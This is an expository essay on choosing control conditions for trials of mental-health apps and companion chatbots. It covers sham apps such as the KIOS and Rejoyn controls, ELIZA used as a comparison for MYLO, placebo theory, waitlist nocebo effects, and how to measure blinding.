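Goldberg, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials*, sort controls into 11 types and grade the strength of the comparison from Class V (weakest) to Class I. They first ask whether the researchers intend the control to help people, then consider how intensive it is, whether its intensity and the expectations it raises match the product's, and whether both groups receive it.

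| Type of control | What the control group gets | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Nothing, or a place on a waitlist | V |
| Minimal placebo | A brief activity not meant to help, such as a list-making app | IV |
| Active placebo | An equally demanding app not meant to help | III |
| Minimal usual care | Light care that both groups get, such as a referral | IV |
| Active usual care | Substantial care that both groups get, such as antidepressants | III |
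| Minimal active app | An app meant to help a little, such as one with health information | III |
| Dismantling | The product without one ingredient | I, for that ingredient |
| Additive | A standard program, to which the other group adds an ingredient | I, for that ingredient |
| Comparable app | Another therapeutic app of similar intensity | I |
| Other active treatment | A treatment outside the app that is not a leading one, such as a retreat | II |
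| Leading treatment | An established treatment, such as CBT guided by a clinician | I |

A matched sham is an active placebo, so it falls in the middle of Goldberg and colleagues' ranking of comparisons. They reserve the top class for comparisons with something therapeutic, because a treatment that works is harder to beat than one that isn't supposed to work. This is compatible with the case for shams, but it makes a sham look more like a minimum standard than a gold standard, since an app could beat its sham and still be worse than ordinary CBT.

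The same control chatbot could also fall into two classes. Suppose it chats sympathetically but offers no CBT exercises. If its designers think sympathy helps, the trial is a dismantling study and gives Class I evidence about the exercises. If they think sympathy does nothing, the chatbot is an active placebo and the trial gives Class III evidence about the whole product. The software and the results would be identical in both cases, so a company would need to state its view of sympathy before the trial.

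Goldberg and colleagues don't think any one control suits every stage of research. A waitlist may be enough for an early trial, but later trials need stronger comparisons. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider a true placebo for psychotherapy impossible, an objection that also applies to chatbots.

### A sham app for opioid addiction

Gallegos, Potter and colleagues (2025) developed a sham app at the FDA's request, which they describe in *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*. The real app, KIOS, gives tailored advice to people taking medication for opioid addiction. The FDA had cleared an earlier app for the same condition, reSET-O, after a trial that compared it with usual treatment. Gallegos and colleagues point out that reSET-O's users might have benefited from having any app at all.

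The team showed the FDA its proposed design before starting work. The sham kept KIOS's log-in, colors, buttons, landing pages and emergency contacts. Instead of tailored advice, it gave users true-or-false questions about drugs, based on National Institute on Drug Abuse material, three times a week. KIOS's reminders might suggest taking a slow breath, but the sham's reminders only notified users that this was the reminder they had set.

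The researchers decided in advance that the sham would be suitable if participants believed it was an active intervention and if their depression and quality of life did not improve. It met both criteria in a four-week test with 21 people in Texas, all in stable treatment. Participants logged in 17.8 times on average, and 15 of them met the goal of three times a week. Their average PHQ-9 score rose from 10.7 to 11.8, but neither this change nor any change in quality-of-life scores was significant. In interviews, 19 of 20 participants said they had believed the app was an active intervention.

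The 95% figure is weaker evidence of blinding than it appears. Participants had agreed to test the usability of an app with information about addiction, and nobody had told them that it might be a sham. They also had no real version to compare it with. More of them might have become suspicious in a randomized trial that told them about a sham. Most participants also did not think the app would change their drug use, so even though they believed it was genuine, the sham might not raise their hopes as much as the real KIOS would.

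The second criterion has a problem too. A sham is meant to produce a placebo response, so if it convinces people that they are getting help, some of them should feel better. A complete lack of improvement could mean that the app was inert, that it raised no hopes, or that a small benefit was offset by participants' lives getting slightly worse. Without a comparison group, the researchers couldn't distinguish these. With only 21 people, they had an 80% chance of detecting an average change only if it was at least about 0.6 times the standard deviation of individual changes, so they could easily have missed a benefit of ordinary size. The study is still a useful first step, because it shows that a team can build a sham that people will use for a month.

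### The Rejoyn trial

Rejoyn, an app that does not use AI, has been tested in a full sham-controlled trial. The drug company Otsuka and Click Therapeutics developed it for adults who are still depressed while taking an antidepressant. In each of 18 sessions over six weeks, users see a series of faces, identify the emotions and judge whether each one matches the emotion shown a set number of faces earlier. They also get a short CBT lesson and supportive text messages. The developers think the faces exercise strengthens the brain's control over emotion.

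*Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)* (Rothman, Slomkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of the Mirai trial. The sham was a similar memory exercise with emotionally neutral shapes in place of CT-152's faces. It also sent text messages but had no CBT lessons, so it matched the faces exercise well but the whole product only partly.

The researchers told participants that either app might be effective and did not reveal their hypothesis until the end. Raters who had no other contact with the trial assessed depression by telephone. The researchers asked participants not to tell the raters what was in the app, because a patient who mentioned having trouble with the faces would have revealed which app they had.

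The main outcome was the change after six weeks on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), on which an interviewer rates ten symptoms for a total of 0 to 60. Patients started at about 28. These average improvements come from the summary the FDA (2024) published with its clearance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two apps were equally effective.

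| Outcome | Patients | Rejoyn | Sham | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADRS, week 6 (primary analysis) | 354 | 9.03 | 7.25 | 1.78 | 0.057 |
| MADRS, week 6 (everyone randomized) | 386 | 8.78 | 6.66 | 2.12 | 0.021 |
| PHQ-9, week 6 | 354 | 6.68 | 5.10 | 1.58 | 0.003 |
| MADRS, week 10 | 354 | 10.96 | 9.93 | 1.03 | Not given |

Rejoyn missed its primary endpoint. The p-value for the first row was 0.057, above the 0.049 threshold the researchers had set. They had planned for a difference of 3 points and found one of less than 2. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of patients' changes gives an effect size of about 0.2, and dividing it by the standard deviation of their starting scores gives about 0.3.

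In the interview *Inside Rejoyn*, Daniel Carpenter of Otsuka attributed the better result in the second row to the larger sample, which gave the analysis more power. That can't be the whole explanation, because the difference also grew. The primary analysis left out 32 people who had done no sessions or lacked a necessary assessment. At least 19 lacked an assessment, so the second analysis estimated their scores from other patients' data, and people with missing scores add little power. The PHQ-9 result is stronger, but it was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not adjust for multiple tests.

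Rothman, Slomkowski and colleagues (2025) nevertheless conclude in *A Prescription Digital Therapeutic, CT-152, for Treating Major Depressive Disorder* that the findings support Rejoyn's effectiveness, because independent raters, clinicians and patients all scored it higher than the sham. That agreement makes a small benefit more likely than none. The FDA cleared Rejoyn in March 2024 as substantially equivalent to reSET, an earlier app for substance use disorders. Rejoyn did not have to clearly beat the sham in its trial to be cleared.

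For supporters of shams, the most useful number in the table is 7.25, the average improvement in points among patients who matched shapes. They improved 80% as much as patients who used Rejoyn. Without the sham group, Otsuka could have reported an average improvement of 9 points, which is above the 8 points that *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial* (Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues, 2026) proposes as a meaningful change for a patient. An insurer deciding whether to pay the $200 price would want to know that 50.3% of the Rejoyn group improved by at least 8 points, compared with 44.9% of the sham group.

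Hudgens and colleagues list the sham among the trial's limitations because it may raise expectations and so make the measured effect smaller than it would be against a waitlist. Supporters of shams would say that is the reason to use one. Still, the trial can't show how much of the 7.25 points came from expectation, because every patient was taking an antidepressant and there was no group without an app. The trial may also have underestimated Rejoyn's effect if the shapes exercise helped patients, or overestimated it if the missing CBT lessons made the sham less convincing.

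### Cost and deception

Critics object that shams are expensive because a company has to build a second product and then recruit enough people to detect a small advantage over it. The cost of building the second product seems manageable for software. Gallegos and colleagues reused the KIOS design and filled it with information from a government website. Rothman and colleagues ran nearly all of their trial remotely.

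Recruitment is the larger cost. Detecting an effect as small as acupuncture's advantage over sham would take nearly 800 people, which a small developer may be unable to afford. The staged approach that Goldberg and colleagues recommend would help by letting developers use waitlists at first and pay for a sham only when they want to make a medical claim. Supporters can also reply that customers should know a product's advantage over a sham is small if a company needs 800 people to detect it.

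The charge of deception is harder to answer. Rothman and colleagues defend withholding information by arguing that the risks were minimal, that it did not harm participants and that the trial was impossible otherwise. Afterward, they told participants the hypothesis but not which app they had used. Gallegos and colleagues revealed the sham in their closing interviews. But it is close to false to tell depressed patients that a shapes game may be effective when it was designed to have as little therapeutic effect as possible. Researchers could avoid this by telling participants that some of them will get a sham and concealing only who gets it, as drug trials normally do. Participants may then expect less and look harder for signs that they have the sham. Supporters would add that a trial deceives a few hundred people for a few weeks, while a company that sells an ineffective chatbot may mislead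 far more people for years.

A sham can also delay real treatment. Priebe and Toelle (2019), in *Is there a right control condition in mHealth trials?*, argue that placebos and waitlists may be unsuitable when a disease needs prompt treatment. For such cases, *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions* recommends comparing the app with a proven treatment. Researchers can often avoid the delay by adding the sham to ordinary care, as in the Rejoyn trial, where all participants stayed on antidepressants. Trials of companion chatbots usually have no standard treatment to withhold. But some lonely people are also suicidal, and they may say so to a sham chatbot. The KIOS sham kept the real app's emergency contacts, and a sham chatbot would also have to recognize someone in danger and direct them to help, even if that made it less inert.

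## The case against relying on shams

A sham chatbot that can tell when a user is suicidal has to follow what the user writes, which is already part of what a companion chatbot does. Some critics therefore argue that no believable conversation can be inert. Others object that even a trial with a perfect sham would answer the wrong question, because users get the whole product, not one ingredient of it. The two objections are independent, and each has a good reply.

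### Feeling heard as the ingredient

In the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's account of placebos, every treatment comes with a theory of why it works. He called the parts that produce the improvement, according to that theory, characteristic factors, and everything else incidental. In an antidepressant pill, the drug is characteristic, while the pill's color and the doctor's reassurance are incidental. A treatment is a placebo for a particular disorder if none of its characteristic factors helps with that disorder. Whether something is a placebo therefore depends on the disorder, and even sugar is a real treatment for low blood sugar.

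A good sham keeps the incidental factors and drops the characteristic ones. Designers of an AI therapy app can at least attempt this, because they attribute its benefits to the CBT exercises and treat the sympathetic tone as incidental. The obvious theory of a companion chatbot is that people feel less lonely when something seems to listen to them and understand, so a reply such as "That sounds exhausting" is characteristic there. Users would soon notice if a sham companion didn't make them feel heard, but a sham that did would contain the ingredient under test.

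Psychotherapy researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* (Locher, Gaab and Blease, 2018) describes the "common factors" that nearly all talking therapies share, including an empathetic practitioner, an explanation of why the therapy should help, and expressions of hope. A placebo therapy would need all of these without the technique being tested. It would also need to fool both the patient and the therapist, who can hardly avoid knowing which therapy they are giving.

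Some researchers tried to make the conversation inert by restricting its topics. *The reasons for its effectiveness, however, remain in dispute* (Gaab, 2022) repeats a list by the psychologist Irving Kirsch and others of topics discussed in placebo therapies, including hobbies, newspapers, favorite foods, football, pets and television shows. Someone seeking help for depression would probably not expect to get better by discussing these topics. Locher and colleagues report that therapy has a smaller advantage over controls that match it in the number and length of sessions, the therapist's training and the freedom to talk about relevant problems. Earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of therapy, or the better-matched controls may have become therapies themselves.

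According to Gaab, Kirsch argued in 1978 that cognitive therapies work by changing what patients believe and expect, which is also how many psychologists defined a placebo. If so, subtracting the effect of expectation would also subtract part of the therapy, and Kirsch suspected that researchers who tried to do so were "on the wrong track". He also noticed that placebos sometimes become treatments. Gaab's example is interpersonal therapy, which went from control condition to accepted treatment.

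The best reply to this objection is that a control only has to lack the factor that researchers think produces the benefit, as Blease (2018) argues in *Psychotherapy and Placebos*. A chatbot that listens well is therefore a fair control for CBT exercises, even if listening helps. If listening is the hypothesized factor, researchers can test one part of it, such as whether remembering last week's conversation matters. A company that raises the objection also undercuts its own product, because if any friendly conversation relieves loneliness, customers have little reason to pay for this one.

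This reply works well for AI therapy apps, whose makers usually attribute the benefits to a technique. It works only partly for companions, because a trial against a sham that also listens can measure the added benefit of better listening but not the effect of listening itself.

### Three trials with ELIZA

Researchers in Manchester and Sheffield ran into this difficulty with much simpler programs. They were testing Manage Your Life Online (MYLO), which looks for key terms in what a user types and asks questions meant to help the user see a problem differently. Their control was a version of ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. ELIZA turns users' statements into questions, so a user who mentions their father may get the reply "Your father?" It imitates a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who held that change comes from empathy and acceptance. By his theory, the control was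 imitating the characteristic factors of a real therapy.

In *Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)*, Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 48 students to discuss a current problem with either MYLO or a comparison program. Distress, depression, anxiety and stress fell in both groups. Students found MYLO more helpful and made more progress on their problems with it. Those who expected more from computer-based help tended to report more benefit.

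Two larger trials followed. *Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018) analyzed data from 171 students and university staff. *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving* (Bennion, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) recruited 112 people aged 51 to 90 and gave ELIZA the same screen layout as MYLO. In both trials, participants rated their distress about the problem from 0 to 10.

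| Trial | Program | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues | MYLO | 6.42 | 5.12 | 4.29 |
| Bird and colleagues | ELIZA | 6.34 | 5.47 | 4.78 |
| Bennion and colleagues | MYLO | 6.17 | 3.68 | 3.21 |
| Bennion and colleagues | ELIZA | 6.02 | 4.45 | 4.23 |

Bird and colleagues found no significant difference in distress between the programs, although participants rated MYLO as more helpful and spent an average of 13 minutes with it, compared with 5 for ELIZA. With about 85 people per group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The two-week figures are also unreliable, because 104 of the 171 participants didn't return and the researchers reused those participants' earlier scores. Bennion and colleagues kept far more of their participants and found an advantage for MYLO of about 0.4 standard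 deviations at two weeks, which only just reached significance. They found no difference on a broader questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress.

The fall in distress among ELIZA users may not mean that ELIZA helped them. Older participants' distress fell by 1.6 points, but they rated ELIZA's helpfulness at only 1.4 out of 10. On the broader questionnaire, which covers the past week, ELIZA users' average total fell from 28.5 before a single 15-minute conversation to 20.6 after it. The conversation couldn't change how they had felt over the preceding week, so much of that fall must come from answering the same questions again, from a better mood coloring their memories, or from a wish to please.

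None of the three trials had an untreated group, so they can't show whether both programs helped or neither did. (Kuta and colleagues' 2026 trial with ChatGPT did have one.) A control conversation can also do harm. *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People* describes a MYLO user who felt worse because the program asked questions without giving advice. A sham that frustrated people in this way would make the real product look better than it was.

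### The benefit of the whole package

The other objection to shams is that even a perfect one would not reproduce the choice users face. A lonely person chooses between the product and whatever else they might do that evening, like the acupuncture patients whose choice Vickers and colleagues emphasized. A pragmatic trial reproduces that choice by comparing the product with what people would otherwise do, under ordinary conditions. It counts any contribution from the product's manner, routine and promise of help as part of the benefit.

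That contribution can be large. *Components of placebo effect* (Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues, 2008) randomly assigned 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, which causes recurrent abdominal pain, to one of three groups. One group stayed on a waitlist, and the other two had six sessions with retracting needles over three weeks. In the "limited" group, the acupuncturist spent less than five minutes on introductions, explained that the study didn't allow conversation, placed the fake needles and left the patient alone for 20 minutes.

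The third group got the same needles in the same rooms, but their first visit lasted 45 minutes. The acupuncturist asked about the patient's symptoms, relationships and understanding of the illness, listened actively, expressed sympathy and spent 20 seconds in thoughtful silence. The researchers scripted these behaviors and checked them on video. They did not allow relaxation training, CBT or counseling.

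| Outcome after three weeks | Waitlist | Sham needles | Sham needles and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Average fall in symptom severity (scale of 0 to 500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Average gain in quality of life (scale of 0 to 100) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

The needles alone produced more relief than the waitlist, but symptom severity and quality of life did not differ significantly. Adding the warm practitioner improved every measure. Kaptchuk and colleagues note that a relief rate of 62% is comparable to rates in drug trials for the condition.

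The trial doesn't isolate warmth, because the friendly acupuncturists also told patients how confident they were in the treatment. Patients may also have been disappointed to be treated by someone who had been told not to talk, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. All the outcomes were self-reported. Still, a standard sham-controlled trial of acupuncture would have given both groups the warm conversation and subtracted its effect, even though warm conversation is what a companion chatbot offers.

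Pain and mood may be especially responsive to this kind of care. In *The placebo is powerful*, Wampold, Minami and colleagues (2005) reanalyzed trials with both placebo and untreated groups. They concluded that the placebo effect approaches the treatment effect when the disorder is one that placebos can influence and the trial can detect the effect. Trials of the whole package can also include elements that would be hard to fit into a sham trial. In *Acupuncture for irritable bowel syndrome*, a pragmatic trial, acupuncturists could give explanations and lifestyle advice as part of the treatment. As a result, the researchers could not say how much each part contributed.

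Evidence from open placebos, which people take knowing what they are, suggests that the package can work without deceiving the user. In *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010), patients with irritable bowel syndrome who knowingly took placebo pills reported more relief than patients who had the same amount of contact with staff but no pills. *Non-deceptive placebo pills reduce stress, anxiety, and depression* (Dolan, 2025) describes a two-week trial by Guevarra and colleagues in young adults under stress from the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who received placebo pills by mail became less stressed, anxious and depressed, while those who received nothing showed little or no improvement.

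The mailed-pill trial is weaker evidence than it sounds because the pill group also had four video sessions with the researchers and the control group had none, so attention could explain the result. The participants' expectations didn't predict how much they improved, which makes it harder to attribute the pills' effect to hope. In both trials, people who got no pills knew they were missing out. Gaab, Kossowsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale* that most placebo research has used medical explanations, so little is known about placebos given with a psychological one.

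Blease (2025), in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, describes a closer parallel, a study in which people felt more understood by AI-written messages than by human-written ones. The advantage shrank when they learned that an AI wrote the messages. When the messages were correctly labeled from the start, people rated the two kinds about equally. So a chatbot may not need to pass as human to make people feel heard, although Blease stresses that direct evidence on placebo effects from digital tools is still lacking.

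### The objection from hype

If only the total benefit counts, a company can raise it by advertising, without changing its chatbot. It could hire a famous psychologist to praise the chatbot and record a larger effect in its next trial against a waitlist. Gaab tells the story of Franz Anton Mesmer, who claimed to heal people with "animal magnetism". In 1784 a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin concluded that the effects on his patients were real but came from imagination. Gaab quotes a later psychologist's remark that if the commissioners had asked only whether the treatment worked better than no treatment, they might have endorsed it.

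Hope might also wear off. Kaptchuk and colleagues followed some of their patients for another three weeks, and the benefits lasted. But the share who believed they were getting real acupuncture fell from 76% to 56% in the group without the warm practitioner, while it stayed at 84% in the warm group. Six weeks is also short compared with how long people may use a companion. And a free app might raise just as much hope.

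Defenders of the package argument can accept all this and still reject shams. They can ask for a longer trial to see whether the benefit lasts, and for a comparison with something cheap that also raises hope. Many people already turn to free general assistants for emotional support, so the realistic alternative to a paid chatbot is seldom nothing. If a paid companion beats a waitlist but not a free assistant, it has a real total benefit, but users have no reason to pay for it. A pragmatic comparison of this kind removes much of the reward for hype, though not all of it, since the paid product may still have better advertising.

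The package argument can guide decisions about what to use or pay for, but it can't support a company's claim that its technique or its AI is what made people better.

### When the effects don't add up

A sham trial may give the wrong estimate of the ingredient's effect even if the sham is inert and every participant believes in it. In the invented loneliness trial, the companion, sham and waitlist groups improved by 6, 4 and 1 points, so subtracting the sham group's result credits the ingredient with 2 points. That is correct only if the ingredient adds the same amount whether or not people expect the companion to help. Checking this would require a fourth group that used the companion without expecting anything from it.

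| How the companion and hope combine | What the fourth group would gain |
|---|---|
| Their effects add up | 3 points |
| The companion works only for people with hope | 1 point |
| The companion and hope partly produce the same relief | 5 points |

A limit on how much a person can improve can produce the result in the last row. Suppose a new parent scores 10 on the PHQ-9, and 4 of those points reflect tiredness and broken sleep that no chatbot can relieve. The score can fall by at most 6. If hope alone would lower it by 5 points and the app's exercises alone by 4, a sham would lower it by 5 and the real app by 6. The trial would show a difference of 1 point, a quarter of what the exercises can achieve alone. The hope might later fade, leaving the real app's user with a 4-point improvement and the sham's user with none.

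A sham comparison can understate the effect of an app's exercises even when there is no hard limit on how far distress can fall. If hope removes 40% of a person's distress and the exercises remove a quarter of what remains, someone starting at 20 would reach 12 with the sham and 9 with the app. The difference is 3 points, although the exercises alone would have lowered the score by 5.

Researchers can look for a ceiling by checking whether the advantage over the sham is larger in people who start with worse symptoms and so have more room to improve. Bird and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that people with at least moderate depression or anxiety improved more than the others, but about equally with MYLO and ELIZA. This doesn't support the idea that a ceiling was hiding an advantage for MYLO, although the trial was too small to rule it out. Even a larger advantage in people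 with worse symptoms wouldn't prove there was a ceiling, since the technique might suit them better.

A more direct test is to vary the ingredient and the hope separately. Kaptchuk and colleagues did something close to this in their trial. After three weeks, they secretly switched half the patients in each needle group to real acupuncture and kept the practitioner's manner the same. This produced all four combinations of real or fake needles with a warm or distant practitioner, but they left that comparison for a separate paper. If the two effects simply add together, real needles should have the same advantage over fake ones with either kind of practitioner.

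Hope is harder to vary in a conversation, because nobody can chat with a program without noticing. Researchers can instead vary the explanation they give users. Locher and colleagues describe an experiment in which healthy volunteers did the same online writing exercise. The researchers told one group that the exercise would improve their mood in the long run, and the other only that mood affected how well people did it. Negative feelings fell over the long term only in the first group. The writing may have needed the explanation to work, or the explanation alone may have caused the improvement. Adding a sham writing task with each explanation would have helped to separate these possibilities. A chatbot trial could use this design by introducing both the real and the sham version enthusiastically to some users and neutrally to others.

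Supporters of shams can reply that people who download a companion usually hope it will help, so the ingredient's added benefit when people are hopeful is what matters in practice. That is a good answer if the question is whether to include the ingredient, but a small difference between the app and the sham doesn't show that the ingredient can't help anyone by itself.

### Whether waitlists do harm

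Researchers who give up on shams often use waitlists instead, which may err in the opposite direction. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014) combined 49 trials of CBT for depression, with 2,730 participants in total, using network meta-analysis, which links trials through the treatments they share. A nocebo effect is harm caused by negative expectations. If some trials compare CBT with a waitlist and others compare it with no treatment, the method can estimate how a waitlist compares with no treatment.

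The odds of responding were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waitlist. If 20% of people on a waitlist got substantially better, about 42% of people with no treatment would. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.3 to 5.7, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers tried to adjust for unpublished trials. They also couldn't carry out their planned check using only high-quality trials. The finding gives reason to suspect that waiting makes people worse, but it falls well short of proving it.

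People on a waitlist may do worse because they put off helping themselves or, as *The Other Side of the Coin* mentions, because they expect little from waiting. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption*, the protocol for a randomized test of this problem, cites a smoking trial in which some people resented the wait and put off quitting, but suggests that the effect may be weaker online. Cunningham and colleagues add that some people may lose heart because they didn't get the help they wanted, which would look the same in the results as putting off change.

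The error could be big enough to matter. Cuijpers and colleagues cite an analysis in which people on waitlists did 0.29 standard deviations worse than people in usual care, about the same as the gap between antidepressants and placebo. Treatment given as part of usual care must account for some of the difference, as it must in their own analysis. They still advise against using waitlists in trials of therapy for adult depression.

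A waitlist can be realistic when people would have to wait anyway. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* gives the example of Britain's National Health Service, where long waits for non-urgent care are normal. But anyone can download a chatbot in a minute, so making lonely people wait a month for a companion creates a situation that exists only in the trial. It would be better to recruit people who are already waiting for a human therapist, give half of them an AI therapy app in the meantime, and promise the others nothing. Any discouragement from waiting for a therapist would then affect both groups. The researchers would need to ask whether people in the group without the app had downloaded a different chatbot.

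### Comparisons that don't need a sham

Trials that remove one component at a time don't require an inert conversation. Both groups could get a good companion chatbot, but only one group's version would remember earlier conversations. The comparison would show what memory adds, and nobody would have to confide in a sham chatbot. Locher and colleagues report that such studies of psychotherapy have found little evidence that complete treatments beat partial ones. The removed components may have done nothing, or the remaining ones may have compensated for the loss, so the additivity problem applies here too. A single component may also have a very small effect, but chatbot companies are better placed than clinics to detect small effects because they can randomly assign features to thousands of users.

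A trial could also give the two groups opposite techniques. Locher and colleagues describe a trial of breathing training for panic disorder that taught some patients to raise the carbon dioxide in their breath and others to lower it. Neither group did better than the other, and the researchers credited what the two treatments had in common. In a chatbot trial, one version could encourage users to explore a painful feeling and the other could encourage them to turn their attention elsewhere, with both versions equally polished and attentive. If users did equally well with both, the direction of the advice probably didn't matter, although two different techniques can also work equally well for different reasons.

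Varying the dose can test whether conversation itself helps. Kaptchuk and colleagues likened their three groups to increasing doses of care, and a trial could similarly assign people at random to talk with a chatbot for 5, 15 or 30 minutes a day. Random assignment is necessary because people who choose to chat for longer may be lonelier to begin with. A larger benefit from longer conversations would suggest that conversation helped, unless people also expected more from a longer session. No difference could mean that 5 minutes was already enough.

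Comparing a chatbot with a human therapist is more demanding. Locher and colleagues recommend comparing therapy from virtual humans with therapy from people before using virtual humans to study individual techniques. They also warn that comparisons between established therapies rarely find substantial differences, and that the results tend to favor whichever therapy the researchers prefer. Matching a human therapist would be good news only if the therapist had helped these particular patients, so the trial would still need a group that received neither treatment.

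For companion chatbots, the most useful comparison may be a cheap activity, such as a daily journal, a weekly call from a volunteer or a language class like the one in the Age-Well trial. Participants would know what they were getting and might expect less from a journal than from an AI, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the conversation. But it would show whether a lonely person gains anything by choosing the chatbot over something already available.

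## Whether users can be blinded and their expectations matched

People who get a journal instead of an AI companion know it, and may expect less improvement. Boot, Simons and colleagues argue in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) that this flaw affects almost all trials of psychological treatments, including those with an active control. Even if the two activities take the same amount of time, researchers can credit the treatment with a difference between the groups only if both groups expected the same improvement, and hardly any trials check whether they did.

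In several studies, people who trained on action video games improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who spent the same time on other games. *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*, from the University of Illinois, describes two surveys of 200 people each. Respondents watched a short video of either an action game (Unreal Tournament) or a game often used as a control (Tetris or The Sims). They then saw the tests and said whether playing that game would improve their scores. Those who watched the action game expected more improvement than those who watched a control game on the same tests where the training studies had found larger gains.

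This doesn't prove that the gains were a placebo effect. People may expect a fast shooting game to sharpen attention because it does. But researchers can't tell which explanation is right if the groups' expectations differ. Expectations also have to match for each outcome. A lonely person might expect a journal to improve their mood as much as a chatbot would, but not to make them feel less alone.

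Before a trial, researchers can survey a separate group of people to find out whether two activities raise similar expectations. In *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?*, Stothart, Simons and colleagues (2014) asked people online how much six months of walking, or of stretching and toning, would improve performance on three mental tests. Respondents expected no more from walking, and on some measures slightly less, so expectations are unlikely to explain why walking groups improve more in real trials. However, the researchers analyzed only 171 of the 657 people they recruited. They excluded, among others, anyone who had heard of research linking exercise to mental ability, and these people probably expect the most from walking. A survey about chatbots should keep people who have read about AI companions, because such people will also sign up for the trial.

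### Recognizing a weak chatbot

Users can form different expectations of two chatbots once they start using them, even if both were described the same way. Unlike an acupuncture patient, a chatbot user can test the treatment by mentioning something they said days earlier or by asking the same question in different words. A sham that sends stock replies will fail both tests. Users who already know ChatGPT will notice this sooner than the students who talked to ELIZA in 2013, most of whom had never used a fluent chatbot.

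Small risks of exposure also add up. If each conversation had a 5% chance of revealing the sham, independently of the others, about 79% of users would have found out after 30 conversations. A 2026 review, *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, describes a similar problem with devices that stimulate a nerve through the ear. The real device causes a sensation that researchers can remove only by making the current too weak to feel. According to the review, only one of its five studies achieved real blinding, and a sham that people can recognize doesn't count as blinding.

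Someone who gets poor replies from a sham may think it is the real product and that the product is bad. If researchers asked which they had, they would then guess "companion" but, like most users of the KIOS sham, they would not expect much from it. Researchers therefore need to measure both what people think they have and how much they expect from it.

### What acupuncture patients believed

In some acupuncture trials, patients' beliefs about their treatment predicted their pain better than the treatment itself did. *Is Acupuncture Analgesia an Expectancy Effect?* (Bausell, Lao and colleagues, 2005) analyzed two trials of acupuncture for pain after dental surgery. Real acupuncture did not reduce pain significantly more than the placebo, but in both trials, patients who believed they had received real acupuncture reported significantly less pain than those who believed they had received the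 placebo. *Can Acupuncture Treatment Be Double-Blinded?* (Vase, Baram and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern among patients who had just had a wisdom tooth removed.

Nobody randomly assigned patients' beliefs about whether the needles were real, so we can't conclude that those beliefs relieved the pain. The relief may instead have caused the beliefs, since a patient whose jaw has stopped hurting has a good reason to think the needles were real.

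Asking patients about their expectations before treatment avoids this problem. *A Systematic Review of the Effect of Expectancy on Treatment Responses* summarizes how Linde and colleagues did this in four German acupuncture trials with 864 patients. Patients with high expectations were more likely to improve by at least half on the trial's main measure. On some outcomes, expectations made more difference with real needles than with sham ones, which suggests that the effects of expectation and needling don't simply add up. Patients with high expectations may also have differed in other ways, such as having a milder illness.

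Other studies did not find this link. In Cherkin and colleagues' toothpick trial, patients who expected a lot from acupuncture did no better than those who expected little. Of the nine studies in the review, five found that expectations affected at least one outcome. None found an effect on objective outcomes such as shoulder mobility, although only three looked for one. This pattern is a concern for companion trials because loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to rely on what people report.

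Retracting sham needles can be very convincing. *The Nonpenetrating Telescopic Sham Needle May Blind Patients with Different Characteristics* (Enblom, Johnsson and colleagues, 2011) reports on 215 cancer patients who received either real acupuncture or treatment with a retracting Park needle to prevent nausea during radiotherapy. The patients knew that some of them would get needles that only rested against the skin. After about 12 sessions, 78% of the real group and 72% of the sham group believed that the needles had gone in. In the sham group, 37% said they had felt or seen signs of penetration.

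How convincing a sham acupuncture needle is depends on where it is applied. In one study covered by *A systematic review of sham acupuncture validation studies* (Lim and Go, 2024), volunteers felt the needle go in during all 20 real applications to the hand, but only 7 of 20 sham ones. On the lower back, they felt it go in during 14 real applications and 10 sham ones. Most of the studies in the review tested healthy volunteers, and Lim and Go warn that the results may not apply to patients. The Japanese needle that had fooled acupuncturists in earlier tests did worse in Vase and colleagues' trial, where up to 83% of acupuncturists and 68% of patients identified the treatment correctly. Researchers should therefore test a sham chatbot on lonely people who already use AI companions. These users may be harder to fool than other volunteers, or easier if they badly want the chatbot to work.

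### Scoring the guesses

To check blinding, researchers ask participants which version they think they received. Bang's blinding index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, turns the answers into a score for each group:

Index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone asked

A score of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, and −1 means everyone guessed wrong. A score of 0 means there were as many correct guesses as wrong ones, as you would expect if people guessed at random. In this invented example, each group has 100 people.

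| Group | Guessed companion | Guessed sham | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 70 | 10 | 20 | (70 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.60 |
| Sham | 60 | 20 | 20 | (20 − 60) ÷ 100 = −0.40 |

Most people in both groups assumed that they had the real product, perhaps because they wanted it. In the sham group, 60 people thought they had the companion, and the same assumption made most guesses in the companion group correct. The 0.60 therefore does not by itself show that blinding failed.

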